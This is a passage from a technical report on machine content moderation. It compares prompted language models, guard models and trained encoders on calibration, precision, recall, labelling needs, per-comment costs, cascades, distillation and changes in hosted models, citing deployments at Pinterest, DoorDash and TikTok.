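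Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the model generally still did better without reasoning. Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning also worked well, though Chegini and colleagues showed this only for a different task, detecting false statements in chatbot answers.

### Meta's two repairs

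Liu and colleagues met the same problem in the reasoning models they trained at Meta. Their first repair follows from the way the score arises. If r is a piece of reasoning the model might write about a comment q, then

p(violation | q) = Σ p(violation | r, q) × p(r | q)

where the sum covers all possible reasoning. A single answer uses only one r. Sampling several answers and averaging their probabilities gives an estimate of the whole sum. If three answers about the bicycle comment give 0.99 and two give 0.02, the average is 0.60, which shows the doubt that each answer hides.

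On one task, this method raised recall at 90% precision by 0.03 with one sampled answer and by 0.05 with four, which took about four times the computing. Using more than four answers brought no further improvement. Averaging accounts for only part of the gain, because the method also sampled tokens at random, whereas the baseline always chose the most likely next token.

The second repair had the model write a first decision after its reasoning, answer some narrower questions, such as whether the content contained a web address, and then write a final decision. On another task, recall at 90% precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59.

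The area under the precision-recall curve rose much less, from 0.77 to 0.89. Recall at 90% precision depends on a single point of that curve, and a few permitted items with very high scores can sharply lower it. For example, if two of the ten highest-scoring items are wrong flags, precision across those ten is 80% and may not reach 90% until much further down the list, if at all. The first model may therefore have been better than 0.05 suggests. Still, both measures improved, and the method is easy to try because the extra answers add little text.

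### Calibration and recalibration

A score of 0.9 is well calibrated if about 90% of the decisions with that score are right. On HateXplain, Iqbal and colleagues found that neither the decision model Jev nor a fully trained DeBERTa encoder met this standard:

| Model | Posts with confidence of at least 90% | Share of those decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 45.5% | 67.4% |
| DeBERTa | 54.1% | 84.2% |

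DeBERTa was confident more often than Jev, and also right more often. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14 percentage points, compared with 28 for Jev. The simple word-based classifier had a gap of only 7 points, although it was less accurate than DeBERTa. DeBERTa clearly overtook Jev in macro-F1 with 250 labels, but needed 2,500 to be better calibrated.

Hu's results also suggest that training for moderation helps. On benchmarks unrelated to their training data, four guard models had an average calibration error of 13 points, against 20.5 for the general models. But better calibration didn't guarantee better detection, since two of the guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 35% and 50% of harmful texts respectively.

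Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct overconfidence. Software converts a probability p to log-odds, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and divides them by a temperature T:

corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

With a T of 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82. Engineers choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a labelled sample. The best values for Hu's general models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the correction cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

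Temperature scaling doesn't change how comments rank by score, so it can't improve the trade-off between precision and recall. A platform that only wants a threshold with 90% precision can find one directly from labelled comments. Recalibration is more useful when the platform needs the probabilities themselves, for instance to apply the same threshold to several rules.

Recalibrating without labels has been less successful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) suggests contextual calibration, which corrects a model's general bias toward one label, when no labelled set is available. Iqbal and colleagues tried a version that measured this bias on empty inputs such as "N/A", and it lowered the macro-F1 of every untrained model on HateXplain by at least 7.6 points.

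### When the share of violations changes

A change in the base rate alters what a score means even if the comments of each kind stay the same. If the share of violations goes from π₀ to π₁, the odds of a violation change by the ratio of the two base-rate odds:

new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a comment violates the rules. On a platform where 1% of comments violate the rules, the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. To flag only comments with a true probability of at least 90%, the platform would need a threshold of about 0.999.

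Iqbal and colleagues simulated changes in the share of each class by redrawing the HateXplain test posts. Averaged over many moderate changes, Jev's calibration error was 27.1 points, about the same as before, so most of it came from existing miscalibration. A correction that estimated the new shares from unlabelled posts reduced the error to 25.4 points. Adding recalibration on labelled posts reduced it to 7.1.

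That recalibration used 1,921 labelled posts, many more than DeBERTa needed in training to become more accurate than Jev. A platform with that many labels should at least try training a classifier, which can improve the decisions as well as the probabilities.

Some failures were much larger than the averages suggest. Iqbal and colleagues fixed a confidence threshold that accepted the most confident 80% of each model's validation decisions. On HateXplain, 42% of Jev's accepted decisions were wrong before the class shares changed, compared with 22% of DeBERTa's. Individual changes in the class shares raised Jev's error rate by up to another 22 percentage points. Real changes may increase errors further, because a news event that brings more hostility usually also brings new kinds of comment.

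### Fine-tuned models when removals are rare

Zhan and colleagues tested their Reddit models on samples from r/changemyview and r/AskReddit, where the trained models had done best and worst. Moderators had removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the comments in these samples. They cite an estimate that about 5% of comments in popular communities are antisocial. The average AUROC was about 0.79 for the trained Mistral NeMo and 0.69 for prompted GPT-4o, and it hardly changed with the share of removed comments.

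AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so that stability doesn't show that rare violations are easy to handle. The figures are also close to the two models' average accuracy on the balanced tests in these communities, 78% and 68%. This would be expected if Zhan and colleagues computed the area from "True" and "False" answers, because the area for a single threshold is the average of recall and the share of permitted comments left alone, which equals accuracy on a balanced test. If so, the result shows that the trained model did better at its default threshold, but not that it ranks comments better at every threshold.

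Judging roughly from the published averages for all 15 communities, the precision of both models would fall from about 77% to about 15% if 5% of comments were violations and error rates stayed the same. The trained model would still catch far more of the violations, but neither model could safely delete comments on its own at these settings.

### Labels for a system that needs no training

A prompted model can start work without labels, but the platform can't know its precision, or choose a threshold that achieves a given precision, until people have judged some of its decisions. The number of labels needed follows from the usual margin of error. To estimate a precision P to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the platform needs about

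n = 1.96² × P × (1 − P) / 0.05²

randomly chosen flagged comments. That is about 140 if precision is near 90%, and 385 if it is near 50%. The platform needs separate labels to choose the threshold, because a threshold that looks best on one sample will usually do a little worse on the next. It also needs a new sample for each rule or language whose precision it wants to know.

Recall takes far more work to measure than precision, because the missed violations are scattered among the comments the model didn't flag. Estimating a recall of 80% to within 5 points takes about 250 violations. If 1% of comments are violations, reviewers would have to read about 25,000 random comments to find that many.

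Pinterest reduces this work by sampling risky and widely viewed content more often, then weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. An item with twice the chance counts half as much, so the estimates still describe everything users saw. Using risk scores increased the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11. A similar method might reduce the 25,000 comments to a few thousand, although any sampled violations with low risk scores would carry large weights and make the estimate less certain.

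Pinterest deploys its prompted models only after comparing them with the majority vote of three human reviewers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes the expert-labelled "golden set" that the company uses for this work, as well as to compare prompts and manage policy changes. Platforms need such a set ready whenever a supplier updates its model, because an update can change the model's decisions, as happened with GPT-4o on Reddit. Platforms that use Perspective will soon need one too, because the service closes at the end of 2026 and a threshold chosen for its scores won't suit its replacement.

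For a small forum, time may be a bigger obstacle than cost. If the forum gets 10,000 comments a month and 1% are violations, a classifier with 80% recall and 90% precision would flag about 89 comments a month, so collecting 140 flagged comments would take about seven weeks. If moderators review every flag during those weeks, their decisions will supply the labels.

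## Cost, speed and combined pipelines

Every model needs test labels. Beyond those, a prompted model costs little to set up, but it processes the policy again with every comment. A trained encoder also needs training labels, engineering work and later retraining, but it processes only the comment and costs very little to run.

### The break-even volume

Let F_p be the starting cost of a prompted model and c_p its cost per comment, and let F_t and c_t be the same costs for a trained model. After n comments, the platform has spent F_p + n × c_p on prompting or F_t + n × c_t on training. The totals are equal when

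n = (F_t − F_p) / (c_p − c_t)

Suppose a platform prompts a model with a policy as long as Bluesky's (about 3,000 words, or roughly 4,000 tokens) and a 50-token comment, and the model gives a 5-token answer. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At that price, 1,000 comments cost $0.41. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026), a comparison of 21 systems, estimates that a trained DeBERTa-based classifier costs about $0.0073 per 1,000 decisions.

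| Item | Prompted GPT-6 Luna | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing the prompt (assumed) | $2,000 | – |
| 5,000 crowd labels at 8 cents | – | $400 |
| Engineering and training (assumed) | – | $10,000 |
| Running cost per 1,000 comments | $0.41 | $0.0073 |

The starting costs differ by $8,400 and the running costs by $0.40 per 1,000 comments, so the totals are equal after about 21 million comments. A platform with a million comments a month would reach that volume in 21 months, and one with four million a day in just over five days.

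The result depends heavily on the prompted model's price. GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 per million input tokens, or $0.05 per million for cached input, which is text that OpenAI has already processed and stored (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens*, 2026). A policy that stays the same from call to call can qualify for the cached price. The decision model Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output (Witteveen, *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions*, 2026).

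| Prompted model | Cost per 1,000 comments | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $8.15 | 1 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $4.08 | 2 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.41 | 21 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, policy always cached | $0.28 | 31 million |
| Jev | $0.17 | 52 million |

These figures leave out any charge for storing the policy or for reasoning before the answer. If GPT-6 Sol wrote 300 tokens of reasoning for each comment, 1,000 comments would cost another $3.

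Upkeep can cost more than a trained model saves. If we also assume that retraining costs an average of $500 a month, the platform saves money over GPT-6 Luna only when it gets more than 1.25 million comments a month. The neighbourhood forum, with 10,000 comments a month and prompts of 190 tokens, would pay about 22 cents a month for Luna, so it might train a model to get better decisions but not to save money.

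A slightly less accurate model can also cost more overall, even if it is much cheaper to run. If a reviewer costs 8 cents per comment, a model that wrongly flags an extra 1% of a million comments adds about $800 in reviewing costs, twice the cost of running Luna on all of them.

A platform can reduce the upfront cost of training by using embeddings, the vectors that a ready-made model produces for each text. Engineers train only a small classifier on these vectors and leave the larger model's weights unchanged. *LionGuard 2* (2025) recommends this as a cheaper alternative to training small guard models, which it notes often need more than a million labelled examples.

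### Checking the sellers' figures

TypeSafe, the maker of Jev, says that the model typically answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds. Benchmark Heaven tested Jev and its rivals in September 2026 on 534 decisions, sent one at a time from a server in Germany:

| Model | Cost per 1,000 decisions | Speed score | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.040 | 83 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | $0.242 | 78 | 97 |
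| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.264 | 82 | 90 |
| DeBERTa-based classifier | about $0.0073 | 66 | 54 |

Jev cost about a sixth as much as the two general models but was only slightly faster. Two days after the test, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at half its predecessor's price or less, so Luna now probably costs at most three times as much as Jev. The DeBERTa-based system was a general substitute for Jev, so its low accuracy is weak evidence of how an encoder trained for one platform's policy would perform.

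Shorter answers can close much of the remaining cost gap. *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) calculates that 400,000 queries would cost $13 with GPT-5 nano and $4.20 with Jev, assuming 250 input tokens and 50 output tokens each. About $8 of the $13 appears to be for output tokens, and a platform that accepted one-token answers would avoid nearly all of that $8.

Models tend to respond faster in speed tests than in real use. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the models tested, also sent one request at a time. It timed most of the models on the machine that ran them. These timings leave out network delays and the queues that form when many users post at once. Pereira says in *SafeChat*, a 2026 talk about moderation at the delivery company DoorDash, that the company's calls to large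 language models take 2 to 10 seconds on average. That is too slow for a chat where every message must pass a check before delivery.

### How a cascade works

A cascade reduces both cost and waiting time by sending only some comments to the slower model:

1. A cheap model scores every comment.
2. Software leaves up comments with low scores and passes the rest on.
3. A costlier model judges the comments it receives.
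4. The platform acts on the verdict, or sends doubtful cases to a person.

If c₁ and c₂ are the two models' costs per comment and f is the share that the software passes on, then

cost per comment = c₁ + f × c₂

If r₁ is the share of violations that the software passes on, and r₂ is the share of those that the second model catches, then

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

Suppose a platform gets a million comments, of which 10,000 are violations. An encoder screens them all, and GPT-6 Sol catches 90% of the violations it receives. The error rates are invented, and the prices are those given above:

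| Encoder's threshold | Violations passed on | Permitted comments passed on | Cost | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 9,900 | $153 | 7,200 |
| Medium | 9,500 | 49,500 | $488 | 8,550 |
| Low | 9,900 | 198,000 | $1,702 | 8,910 |
| No encoder | 10,000 | 990,000 | $8,150 | 9,000 |

With the medium threshold, the cascade catches 95% as many violations as GPT-6 Sol would alone, for 6% of the price. But 500 violations never reach GPT-6 Sol, so even a perfect second model could not catch them. For example, if the encoder gives the bicycle comment a low score because it contains no slur, the comment won't reach GPT-6 Sol, which can recognise insinuations.

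Lowering the threshold from high to medium recovers some of these violations at a cost of about 25 cents each, and lowering it from medium to low recovers more at $3.37 each. The second figure may be too low, because violations with low scores are often subtle and GPT-6 Sol could well catch fewer than 90% of them.

The encoder's misses are hard to find because only about one in 1,900 of the comments it leaves up is a violation. The platform could send a random 1% of those comments to GPT-6 Sol, which would cost $77 per million comments. The sample would include about five missed violations, which is too few to measure recall but may reveal a pattern.

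### Which comments to pass on

The software can pass on the comments for which the first model's predictions are least certain, rather than those that look most harmful. Parikh describes this choice with Chow's reject rule, under which a model should pass an item on when the expected cost of a wrong decision is higher than the cost of a second check. If a wrong decision costs 10 cents and a check by GPT-6 Sol costs 0.8 cents, the software should pass on any comment with more than an 8% chance of error. The rule assumes that the second model is right and that the first model's probabilities are well calibrated.

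*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) gives a formula for the error rate of such a cascade. Let D be 1 for comments that the first model passes on and 0 for the rest. Let E₁ be 1 when the first model would be wrong and E₂ be 1 when the second would be. Then

error rate = (1 − f) × e₁ + f × e₂ + Cov(D, E₂) − Cov(D, E₁)

where e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates on all comments. The first two terms give the error rate if software picked comments at random. The covariances measure how strongly passing a comment on goes together with each model's mistakes. A cascade therefore improves when the first model passes on its own mistakes, and gets worse when the second model is also wrong about those comments.

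For example, suppose the first model is wrong on 10% of comments, the second is wrong on 4%, and the software sends 20% of comments to the second model. If it chooses those comments at random, the combined error rate is 8.8%. If the selected comments contain four-fifths of the first model's mistakes, and the second model is wrong on 15% of the selected comments, which are harder, the combined error rate falls to 5%.

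In the experiments behind the formula, Llama 3.1 405B did poorly on its own but made the best first model because it was better at estimating whether its answers were right. Identifying doubtful cases can matter more than accuracy in a first stage. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that small guard models trained to imitate a larger one handled most inputs reliably but often failed on hard ones. They use a separate router, a model that predicts which inputs need the larger guard model.

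A cascade isn't always worth building. In the example above, putting an encoder in front of GPT-6 Luna would save less than $400 per million comments, and the platform would have two models to test and maintain. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, similarly concludes that mid-sized models can handle most routine traffic without an expensive reasoning model.

### Pipelines in use

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of placing a language model before human raters. It tested Google's PaLM 2 models on 50,000 comments. With its best prompt, the larger model was 90% to 99% accurate on balanced sets covering hate speech, harassment, violent extremism and election misinformation.

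Google then tried the approach on a real review queue governed by more than 20 policies. A single prompt caught 95.1% of the violations and let software decide 41.5% of the queue without human review. In a separate experiment, the model highlighted suspicious passages for human raters, whose precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Thomas and colleagues warn that these highlights could bias raters towards agreeing with the model.

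They estimated that a human rating, at about 8 cents, cost roughly 100 times as much as a model call. At those prices, removing 41.5% of a million items from the queue would save about $33,000 in human review and cost about $800 in model calls. However, the prompt would dismiss nearly 5% of the violations, and only an appeal or a new report could return them to review.

OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner evaluates. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for the result and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if necessary. This suits public posts, which the platform can remove later, but works less well for threats in private messages, which the recipient may already have read.

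DoorDash can't wait either, because a delivery may bring a customer and a courier together within minutes. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), an earlier post with the same title as the talk, describes the company's first design. A free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages. A fast language model checked the rest, and 0.2% of all messages reached a slower, more precise model, which scored each one from 0 to 5 for profanity, threats and sexual content.

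After several months, DoorDash replaced the first two layers with a small model of its own. The remaining language model still gives scores, which let the company match its response to severity. DoorDash censors a swear word, blocks an insult, and lets the recipient of a threat cancel the order without paying. The company reports about 50% fewer safety incidents of low or medium severity. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

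Pereira says in the post that 0.2% of messages reach the language model, but in the talk that less than 10% do. At four million messages a day, that means either 8,000 calls or up to 400,000. Pereira also says in the talk that a small single-digit percentage of messages are unsafe. If 2% were unsafe, a language model that received only 0.2% of messages could catch at most a tenth of the unsafe ones. The percentage given in the talk might include many false flags, but a platform copying the design shouldn't plan on only 0.2% of messages reaching the language model.

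TikTok has a similar system for video, described in *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The first stage compares each new video with a bank of known harmful ones and filters out 97.5% of traffic. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters in its language component judges the rest. With a prompt alone, the same kind of model had a best F1 of 31, below the 37 of an older classifier, but it reached 61 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took about 20 hours on eight A100 processors.

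Wang and colleagues report that the cascade uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on everything. Passing on 2.5% of traffic should take at least 2.5%, so the two figures probably come from different measurements. All their test videos came from those the first stage had passed on, so the scores don't measure how many violations it missed, a risk they acknowledge.

### Distillation

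DoorDash built its small model by distillation, which means training a small model on labels or scores from other models. The usual aim is to get most of a large model's performance at the cost of running an encoder. If the large model gives a comment a probability q of being a violation, engineers can use q in place of the yes-or-no label in the cross-entropy loss. The loss is then lowest when the small model's probability equals q, so if the large model gives the bicycle comment 0.6, training pushes the small model towards 0.6, which preserves some of the uncertainty. DoorDash's first training set contained very abusive messages and harmless ones but little in between, and the resulting scores were nearly all high or low until the team added graded scores from a moderation service.

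The small model also learns the large model's mistakes, such as Claude Haiku's tendency to flag friendly comments that contain "you". Testing against the large model's labels would hide these mistakes. If the large model catches 80% of violations, and the small one catches 95% of those and no others, the small model's measured recall would be 95%, but its real recall would be 76%.

DoorDash's three-layer system produced about 10 million data points for training. If these were a representative sample of DoorDash's traffic, about 90% came from messages that only the free service had checked. Any harmful messages that service missed would have entered the training data labelled as safe.

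Pereira's *After It Works*, a talk about the same system, describes also using the language model's later judgements to train the small model. This can correct the small model's tendency to pass on harmless messages, but not its tendency to clear abuse, because the language model never receives cleared messages. DoorDash learned from complaints that its first layer was clearing abusive abbreviations, and had to collect examples and retrain it. Regularly sending the language model a random sample of cleared messages would be another way to find such gaps.

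Distillation does make a policy change easier, because the platform can edit the prompt, have the large model relabel its stored comments, and retrain the small one. At the prices above, relabelling 100,000 comments would cost $41 with GPT-6 Luna or $815 with GPT-6 Sol, compared with $8,000 for crowd workers at 8 cents each. But the small model won't learn the new rule if the large one doesn't follow it when relabelling.

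### When a hosted model changes

A hosted model runs on another company's computers, so that company can change it. The fall in GPT-4o's recall on Reddit is an example. Zhan and colleagues gave both 2024 releases the same prompts and comments:

| GPT-4o release | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 73.6% | 55.7% | 67.7% |
| August 2024 | 76.3% | 44.7% | 65.8% |

Accuracy fell by only two points, which could easily go unnoticed, but the August release missed 2,166 removed comments that the May release had caught. The test sets contained about 15,000 removed comments, so the drop in recall is a net loss of about 1,650, and the August release must have caught about 500 that the May release missed. Users would have seen looser moderation of some comments and stricter moderation of others, although nobody had edited the rules.

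A platform can often keep using a dated release, as Zhan and colleagues did, until the supplier withdraws it. Prices can also change. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI raises prices for GPT-5.6 Sol and gpt-oss-20b on OpenRouter* (2026), the input price of gpt-oss-20b on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, rose from $0.03 to $0.075 per million tokens in one day. That model has open weights and fits in 16 gigabytes of memory, so a platform could run its own copy and avoid both withdrawals and price changes.

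A trained model stays the same until its owner retrains it, even as users and rules change. DoorDash was on the ninth version of its small model by the time of Pereira's talk. Retraining is more predictable than a supplier's update because the platform can choose when to do it, but someone has to notice that the model is out of date. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not suit later standards.

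Both kinds of model need testing before each change. DoorDash runs new prompts and models on past messages and in shadow mode (on live messages, without acting on the results). Pereira recommends about 1,000 examples for human review, because reviewers given more began to answer carelessly. Running Luna on 1,000 comments costs less than 50 cents, so almost all the expense is human labelling, and the platform can reuse those labels for the next test.

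### Advice from ROOST and Musubi

In October 2026, Ponak and colleagues announced a guide to choosing and routing open safety models, published by ROOST and Musubi. Its criteria for choosing a model are accuracy on the platform's own policy, cost at the platform's scale, speed, and how easily moderators can steer the model when the policy changes. The guide also covers when to use a cascade, how to set thresholds and escalation paths, and when a single model is better.

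These are sensible questions, but Musubi has a commercial interest in the answers. It sells moderation services, and in the announcement it presents its own PolicyLM as the way to apply custom rules to live chat, on the grounds that generative models take seconds per check. DoorDash's experience supports that figure for the models it used, but Benchmark Heaven's results suggest that some general models are now nearly as fast as a decision model when they give short answers. Benchmark Heaven ran its test before PolicyLM's release, so the results can't confirm Musubi's claims about that model.

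Musubi uses Gemini as well as small models to apply customers' policies, according to a promotional article from Google. The article reports F1 scores of 90% to 95% in three pilots, but these scores come from Musubi, and the article gives no details of the test data.

A platform that needs to moderate live chat should test PolicyLM against a small general model and, if it has enough labels, a trained encoder, using the same recent messages sent at the rate of its busiest hour. It should record the slowest 1% of response times as well as the average. A model that usually answers in 50 milliseconds but sometimes takes five seconds may need a fallback for the slow cases. DoorDash keeps an outside moderation service as a backup in case its own servers fail, because sending every message to a language model would cost too much.
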